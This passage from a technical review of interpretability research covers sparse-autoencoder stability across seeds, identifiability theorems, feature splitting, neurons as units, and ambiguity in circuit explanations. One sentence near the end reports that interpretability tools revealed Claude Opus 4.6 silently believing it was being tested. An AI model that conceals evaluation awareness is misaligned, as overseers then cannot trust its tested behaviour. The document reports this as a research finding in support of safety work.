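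Each atom has a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary, and an encoder vector, which detects it. Paulo and Belrose matched the atoms of the two SAEs one to one, first by their encoder vectors and then by their decoder vectors. They counted an atom as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and its cosine similarity to that partner was at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of atoms were shared. When they trained seven more SAEs, about 35% of atoms still appeared in only one of the nine. For 131,000-atom SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of atoms were shared.

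The overlap fell when the SAE had more atoms or used more of them per input, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Many of the atoms that appeared in only one run had explanations that accurately predicted when they were active, so these atoms were not all noise.

Later studies reported quite different numbers. Song and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched atoms of TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations, and concluded that high consistency is attainable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and k = 64. For each atom of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a matching atom, defined as one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, an atom had a match in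 about 75% of the other SAEs. Around 52% of atoms reappeared in nearly every run, and 10% in almost none.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same test as Paulo and Belrose. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the fraction of atoms shared with the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference's with much less data, so good reconstruction does not show that the atoms would stay the same with more training data.

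| Study | Model | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Same test | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Language-model activations | Average decoder cosine after matching | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Chance that another run has an atom with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |
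| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Paulo and Belrose's test, 50 million against 500 million tokens | 29% |

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. An average cosine of 0.80 is compatible with a low shared fraction. If half the matched atoms had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80 but only half would pass the threshold. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to agree, which the GPT-2 study does not. Whether atoms are matched one to one or with their nearest neighbour makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose tried both methods, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, and both groups got nearly the same matches either way.

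The sizes of the SAEs explain some of the remaining difference in overlap. Those trained on Pythia had twice as many atoms as those trained on GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose's tests show that extra atoms lower the overlap. The studies also used different models, layers and training lengths, so nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributes.

Even the stricter test accepts a cosine of 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees. In the two-dimensional example, d₃ would therefore count as a match for both d₁ and d₂, although it is an equal mixture of them.

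Ghosh and colleagues also report a looser figure, which counts matches however small the cosines. At 50 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave 83% of atoms the same partner. This figure may be inflated because the two SAEs probably started from the same random weights. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both SAEs, one of them despite an average cosine below 0.2, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been different.

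### Local optima or a real ambiguity

Seed dependence may arise because training fails to reach the objective's single best solution, or because the objective has several equally good ones. Only the second is a failure of identifiability. A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues has a separate condition to rule out each cause. Given a shared objective and enough data, the atoms of two runs converge if both runs reach an optimum and every optimum contains the same features.

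Paulo and Belrose attribute their results to the first cause, since the objective has many local optima. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the second. The unstable atoms in their SAEs occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones (by one measure, about 59–65% of the space, compared with 80–81% for the stable atoms), and they occupied much the same space in every run. This would happen if each run found the same region of activation space but learned different axes within it.

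Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features had unrelated directions, and another 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but atoms for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different pairs of atoms can produce the same vector in a plane, just as several pairs produced (2, 1). They caution that real SAEs may also have unstable atoms for other reasons.

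Unstable atoms also matter less to the reconstruction. Removing stable atoms damaged it far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic explanations of unstable atoms tended to mention spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while those of stable atoms more often described phrases or grammatical roles. Longer training reduced the fraction of unstable atoms, but this levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

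Changing the type of SAE had a larger effect. With an L1 penalty, only 0.3% of atoms were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off, but had to train several TopK SAEs to obtain one. They pooled the atoms from these runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE.

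### A condition that data can test

Nelson and colleagues set out to design an SAE whose dictionary and codes are both stable across runs. They first weaken the restricted isometry property so that it covers only the sets of atoms that occur in the data. For two inputs drawn independently, let S be the set of atoms active for at least one of them. The dictionary has the *approximate* restricted isometry property if the inequality holds for every such S and all coefficients on it. Even 500 million inputs give only about 10¹⁷ pairs, and so at most that many sets, while the original property covers 10¹⁷⁰.

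To estimate how well a dictionary meets the condition, they use

R(S) = tr(G²)/|S| − 1,

where G is the matrix of cosines between the atoms in S. This is the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in S, averaged over atoms. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions it would be about 0.10. A TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M had a value of 0.18, so the atoms it used together overlapped more than random directions would.

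Their main theorem compares two SAEs that both meet this condition. It also requires that:

- for every atom, there are two inputs that have only that atom in common;
- no two atoms always occur together;
- for each set of active atoms, the coefficients vary in all k dimensions;
- the reconstruction error is small for every input.

Up to order and sign, the differences between the two SAEs' atoms and codes then shrink to zero in proportion to the reconstruction error. The co-occurrence requirement is natural because reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always appear together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

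In the proof, each set of active atoms spans a flat k-dimensional patch. If both SAEs reconstruct the data well, each patch of the first must lie close to a patch of the second. So if two patches of the first SAE share exactly one atom, the corresponding patches of the second must also share exactly one, and the proof matches these two atoms. The theorem about image pairs with unknown shared factors uses the same kind of overlap to isolate each factor.

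While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, with help from GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. The proof requires a varied batch of inputs that also share a set of active atoms in the second SAE, so they strengthened the assumption and repaired the argument. Lean has checked the final error bounds, but not the step that derives the varied batch from the new assumption.

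Trained SAEs are far from meeting the theorem's requirement on reconstruction error. For k = 40, its formula requires an error below about 0.7% of the length of the largest input, even if the atoms are perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues scale their inputs to length 1, and their SAEs on Pythia have squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18, or errors of about 40% of the input length. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that these SAEs are stable, though it can suggest how to make SAEs more stable.

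### Three changes to the autoencoder

The theory led Nelson and colleagues to make three changes to the TopK SAE, adding them one at a time:

1. They allow negative coefficients and keep the k largest in absolute value. An ordinary TopK SAE often learns two opposite atoms for one direction, which wastes capacity and makes the dictionary as coherent as possible.
2. They penalise R(S), using the 80 atoms with the largest coefficients for each input before the code is cut to 40.
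3. They replace the one-step encoder with one that refines the code in five steps, since a single matrix multiplication may be unable to find the best code even for a good dictionary.

These models were tested on activations from Pythia-160M and on artificial data built from 4,096 random directions. Code overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs' codes divided by the number active in either. Dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms.

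| Model | Code overlap, artificial data | Code overlap, Pythia | Dictionary agreement, Pythia | Squared error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On the artificial data, the full model gave almost identical codes in every run. The encoder made the decisive difference, because once negative coefficients were allowed, the dictionaries were already good enough for orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower standard algorithm, to reach an overlap of 0.914, while the SAE's own encoder reached only 0.487. The comparison with TopK is less fair because the true coefficients had both signs. A TopK SAE needs two atoms to represent each such feature, but it had only as many atoms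 as features.

On Pythia, the full model had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest code overlap. Two runs of the full model agreed on about 22 of the 40 atoms active for a typical input, compared with about 23 for the plain TopK baseline and about 31 for the version with only the first change. The results were similar on DINOv2, an image model, where code overlap was 0.356 for the full model, 0.519 for the baseline, and highest, at 0.585, for the version with the penalty but the simple encoder.

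The baseline also shows that a dictionary can be stable even when its codes are not. Its matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, close to the 0.80 that Song and colleagues regard as high, yet two runs represented the same activation with substantially different sets of atoms.

Code overlap counts every active atom equally, however small its coefficient. On Pythia, the full model did better than the baseline when measured by the distance between two runs' codes relative to their length (0.30 against 0.49). Its runs may therefore differ mainly in atoms with small coefficients.

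Nelson and colleagues attribute the poor overlap mostly to optimisation, and say that the SAEs may also be too small to represent the activations well. More fundamentally, the assumption of sparse sums may be wrong for these activations, although the artificial data satisfy it by construction. If real activations are not sums of about 40 directions from a fixed list, a better encoder can lower the error without increasing the overlap between runs.

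### Training that provably finds the features

Training may not find a solution even when a theorem shows that it is unique. Chen and colleagues proved that one training method does find it when each data point is a sum of at most s features with non-negative coefficients. Their model allows more features than dimensions. Because these assumptions still allow several factorisations of the same data, they add conditions that make the features identifiable.

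Bias adaptation controls how often each unit of the encoder is active. Each unit has a bias, a constant added to its input, which training adjusts so that the unit is active on a small but nonzero share of the data. The L1 penalty instead makes codes sparse by shrinking all the coefficients. Under the stated conditions, bias adaptation recovers every feature.

For real models, Chen and colleagues developed a version of the algorithm that assigns different target frequencies to different groups of units. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it matched the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and gave more consistent atoms than TopK. The proof covers only a simplified version of the algorithm on data generated from the assumed data model, so the consistency on Qwen is an experimental finding.

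### Feature splitting and the number of features

Researchers know how many features artificial data contains and can give the SAE that many atoms, but for a real network they have to choose the number, and the choice changes what the SAE finds. A small SAE may have one atom that responds to text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger SAE has separate atoms for the digits, the letters and base64 that encodes ASCII text. This is called feature splitting. In a related effect, feature absorption, an atom for words that start with S may stay inactive for "short" because another atom already responds to that word.

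*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) showed that both effects follow from the objective of reconstruction with an L1 penalty. Suppose a network represents a labrador as a "dog" direction plus a perpendicular "labrador" direction, each with coefficient 1. Using a separate atom for each direction gives a penalty of 2. A single atom along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. The optimal dictionary therefore has a labrador atom that replaces "dog" instead of adding to it. The old "dog" atom either splits into breeds or remains active only for the other dogs.

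More generally, Dorrell derived a condition that every pair of atoms in an optimal dictionary must meet. It rules out any atom that is active only when another one is, unless the two point in the same direction. For example, an optimal dictionary could not contain both a "dog" atom and a "labrador" atom with their everyday meanings, even if the network represented both. Independent features and mutually exclusive categories easily meet the condition.

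Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of atoms. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code, or activations from distant layers. Violations can therefore show that an SAE no longer suits the data. Their absence does not show that the atoms match the network's features, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary.

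The same theory explains why a dictionary with non-negative coefficients can contain pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions, which would be unnecessary if coefficients could be negative. For a quantity that varies along a single line, the best non-negative dictionary uses such a pair if the quantity is away from its minimum more than half the time, while one atom is enough if it is away from its minimum less often.

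Splitting also doesn't naturally stop at the level of human concepts. If an SAE has spare atoms, replacing two active atoms with one that points at the data point never increases the penalty, and reduces it whenever the two point in different directions. With unlimited width, one atom per data point is therefore optimal, though data points on the same ray from the offset b can share an atom. Two runs with a limited number of atoms might also split different concepts, which could contribute to the lower overlap between larger SAEs.

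Dorrell shows that extra atoms stop helping exactly when the reconstruction error of every data point is at most λ, the strength of the L1 penalty. The number of atoms in the best dictionary thus depends on λ, which the researcher chooses.

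## What the true features of a trained network could be

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders often hope to find the true features of a network, but that phrase can mean at least three things:

- *Factors* are the variables in the world that produced the data.
- *Working variables* are the quantities that the network's own computation uses on the way from input to output.
- *Stable features* are whatever an analysis method returns every time someone applies it.

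According to Nelson and colleagues, interpretability researchers often describe their goal as recovering the concepts that generated the data. But a claim that a language model bases its answer on a certain feature is about a variable the model uses to compute that answer. The claim can be true even if the feature matches nothing in the world.

### Three answers for one small network

Suppose a program draws rectangles whose width w and height h are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1 in suitable units. A network learns to tell whether the perimeter is above average, that is, whether w + h is positive. Its last hidden layer has two activations, a₁ = w and a₂ = w + h, and its answer depends only on a₂.

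An analyst applies principal component analysis to this layer. The covariance matrix of the activations is [[1, 1], [1, 2]], and its leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1.62). With enough data, every run therefore returns a₁ + 1.62a₂, which is a multiple of 1.62w + h.

| Quantity | Factor | Working variable at this layer | Leading component in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Yes | No | No |
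| w + h | No | Yes | No |
| 1.62w + h | No | No | Yes |

A probe, which is a linear classifier or regression trained on the activations, would recover both width and height perfectly. Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue a great deal of information in the activations of language networks. Barez and colleagues warn that drawing conclusions from the presence of information requires care. Here a₁ contains the width, but overwriting a₁ never changes the answer.

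Stability can also refer to the network or to the analysis. A retrained network might have h instead of w as its first activation and still give the same answers. The leading component would then be w + 1.62h, but the working variable would still be w + h.

### What the impossibility theorem implies for a network

The impossibility theorem assumes that the learner sees only observations, so it does not rule out finding a network's features by other means. Someone who analyses a network also has its weights, can compute its activations for any input, and can overwrite an activation and rerun the remaining layers. In the rectangle network, two such interventions are enough to show that the answer depends on a₂ and not on a₁.

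The weights help much less with identifying the factors behind the images. Training on unlabelled images gives the same distribution over final weights whichever of the theorem's two candidate programs generated the images. Intervening on activations doesn't help either, because it changes the network, not the process that generated the images.

The theorem also allows any mixing function and assumes no reason to prefer one program to its rival. In a network's own computation, the function is fixed and an analyst can inspect it. If a decoder applied extra nonlinear steps to undo an entangling map, the analyst could find those steps in the weights.

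The remaining premise, that the factors are independent, matters little here. Working variables are often dependent (the correlation between w and w + h is 0.71), but an analyst who can intervene does not need independence to tell them apart.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out finding a network's working variables. But one layer can include a step that another layer undoes, and then the weights don't determine where one step ends and the next begins.

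### Ambiguities that remain in the weights

Suppose a hidden layer computes u = W₁x and the next layer computes W₂u, with no nonlinear function between them. For any invertible matrix M,

W₂u = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁x).

A network with weights MW₁ and W₂M⁻¹ therefore computes the same function, but its hidden activations are Mu instead of u. At such a site, knowing the function gives us no reason to prefer one set of axes to another.

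A ReLU layer, which computes W₂ReLU(u), allows far fewer changes. We can reorder the neurons if we also reorder their outgoing weights. We can also multiply a neuron's input by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, 3·ReLU(2x − 1) equals 1.5·ReLU(4x − 2) for every x.

Mixing the neurons generally fails because the output of a ReLU layer bends exactly where one of the entries of u passes through zero. To give the same function, the entries of Mu would have to produce bends in the same places. Each entry of Mu must then be zero exactly where some entry of u is zero, which makes it a multiple of that entry. A negative multiple does not work, since ReLU(−u) is zero wherever ReLU(u) is positive. Exceptions include two neurons with identical incoming weights, which can divide their outgoing weights between them in any proportion.

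Many current language models use gated neurons instead. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the results. Rescaling the gate changes the network's function, but the function stays the same if we multiply the other sum by any nonzero number and divide the outgoing weights by the same number. Even the sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore a convention.

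| Site in the network | Changes of coordinates that preserve the function |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | Any invertible matrix |
| Residual stream with length normalisation | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |
| ReLU neurons | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| Gated neurons | Reordering and rescaling, including changes of sign |

The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, adds its output. The network's function has no preferred axes in this vector, but training may still create some. Caples notes in a LessWrong post that some dimensions of the stream are much larger than others, which theories of the architecture do not predict. Anthropic researchers ruled out several causes, leaving the hypothesis that the Adam optimiser is responsible because it normalises each dimension's updates separately.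 Such axes would reflect an inductive bias of training, like the axes that a VAE learns.

ReLU and gated layers thus determine their neurons up to order and scale, which is as strong as the guarantee linear ICA gives for non-Gaussian factors. But this does not make the neurons meaningful. A neuron that responded equally to cats and cars would be just as well determined as one that responded only to cats.

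### The case for neurons as units

The best-known neuron with unrelated meanings, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers attributed such mixtures to superposition and turned to tools such as SAEs. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who took part in that early work, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence.

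Cammarata found that architectural improvements, with no change in model size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret. Much of the remaining mixing seems to arise as a neuron's role gradually expands. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job, and Cammarata calls the whole account a working hypothesis.

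Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether short descriptions of neurons make correct predictions. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

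*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) considers both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of a Gospel. The questions have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John" (for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

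That figure depends on the J-lens, which they used to translate a neuron's output into words. The J-lens averages the effects of small changes over many positions in text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) report that some of these positions add a lot of noise.

The symmetries of the weights support part of this case. Neurons are a distinguished set of coordinates, and they can be found without training a second model, so the result doesn't depend on the random seed of an SAE. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do.

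However, neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, which is a linear site, and later layers receive only the total. If a layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, as is usual, many combinations of neuron activations produce the same total, just as several SAE codes can produce the same vector. So a neuron can be a well-defined step in computing the total even if later layers don't use its activation separately.

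A neuron's meaning also depends on the size of the network. In Cammarata's image models, a small network has one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has neurons for particular kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, except that the number of units here is part of the network rather than the analyst's choice.

An explanation can still be long when each neuron is readable. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

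Evidence supports other units too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components explain the image model AlexNet better than neurons do. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) finds that groups of neurons that are active together work better than SAE features for steering language models (changing their behaviour by altering their activations).

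### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Even if everyone agreed on the units, several accounts of what they compute could fit the network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such accounts for a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is true. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", then checks whether only the first is true. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true.

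Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the task alone. They ran every possible circuit separately and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

A single neuron can have several interpretations as a logic gate because its activation is a number, while a gate's output is only true or false. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when only B is true, 0.5 when only A is true, and 1 when both are true. If "true" means an activation above 0.2, the neuron computes "A or B". With a threshold of 0.45 it copies A, and with a threshold of 0.8 it computes "A and B".

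Their other approach started from a known algorithm and looked for its intermediate variables in the network, using a causal test called an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one input and save the activations that supposedly represent a variable.
2. Run it on a second input, but replace those activations with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the output matches what the algorithm gives after the same replacement.

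For example, "A or B" is true when both inputs are true. If we insert that value into a run in which both inputs are false, the first XOR algorithm outputs "true", so the network should too. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to locate them in the network that passed every such test, with at least one for each algorithm.

Increasing the number of neurons per hidden layer from two to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

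These counts partly reflect lenient criteria. A circuit qualifies if it gives the right outputs after the rest of the network is removed, even if the full network relies on the removed parts. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria requiring a causal justification for leaving components out. They also doubt that a preference for small circuits would resolve the problem, since one extra node is a weak reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

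The XOR network's computation was fully visible. The ambiguity came from replacing a complete description of it with a simpler one, and anyone who wants to understand a large model has to do the same.

### When a causal test is too easy to pass

Interchange interventions can act on transformed activations instead of whole neurons. Analysts often apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to the activations, exchange some of the resulting coordinates, and then apply φ⁻¹. The map is usually linear, in keeping with the hypothesis that networks encode concepts as directions.

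Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm perfectly if φ can be any invertible function. The assumptions are roughly that different inputs lead to different activations and that the later layers can produce every output. Because the activations distinguish the inputs, φ can itself compute the algorithm's variables from them. After the exchange, φ⁻¹ can map the result to activations that lead to the required output.

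Sutter and colleagues experimented on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to", where the answer is "Anna". With a flexible alignment map, the match between model and algorithm reached 100%. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

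An analyst who allows every map φ in effect restores the theorem's premise that any mixing function is possible. Restricting φ to linear maps removes the problem, but there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear test could miss those. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex φ may be. However, they found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so an analyst can learn something by comparing a trained network with an untrained one.

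*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes a wider case for such comparisons. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses that did not correct for the number of statistical tests identified regions of its brain that predicted emotional situations. Probes, SAEs and causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of random networks. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

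### Explanations that work without being unique

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation does not have to be unique if it lets us predict and control behaviour. Physicists, for instance, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which use different basic quantities but give the same predictions.

Several interpretability tools partly meet this practical standard. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do and help auditors find hidden behaviours, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

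Natural language autoencoders turn activations into text and back. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained them only to reconstruct the activations, with no explicit reward for faithful descriptions. The descriptions still helped Anthropic find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

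Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities accordingly. Its long-term aim had been to decompose networks into components and explain how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that the team needs to investigate why models misbehave. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

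These decisions show that two laboratories consider partial explanations worth having now. They leave open whether unique explanations are possible, because Lindsey's reasons concern urgency and usefulness rather than identifiability.

The rectangle network shows what a merely useful explanation can miss. Its leading principal component, 1.62w + h, correlates at 0.97 with the working variable w + h, so it predicts the network's answers well. Moving the activations along the component's direction also changes a₂, so it can change the answer. But on rectangles whose width and height correlate at −0.9, the component's correlation with the working variable falls to 0.70. For a rectangle with w = −1 and h = 1.3, the component is negative, while the network correctly answers that the perimeter is above average. The analyst could have found the error before the data changed by increasing a₁ alone,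 which raises the component but leaves the answer the same.
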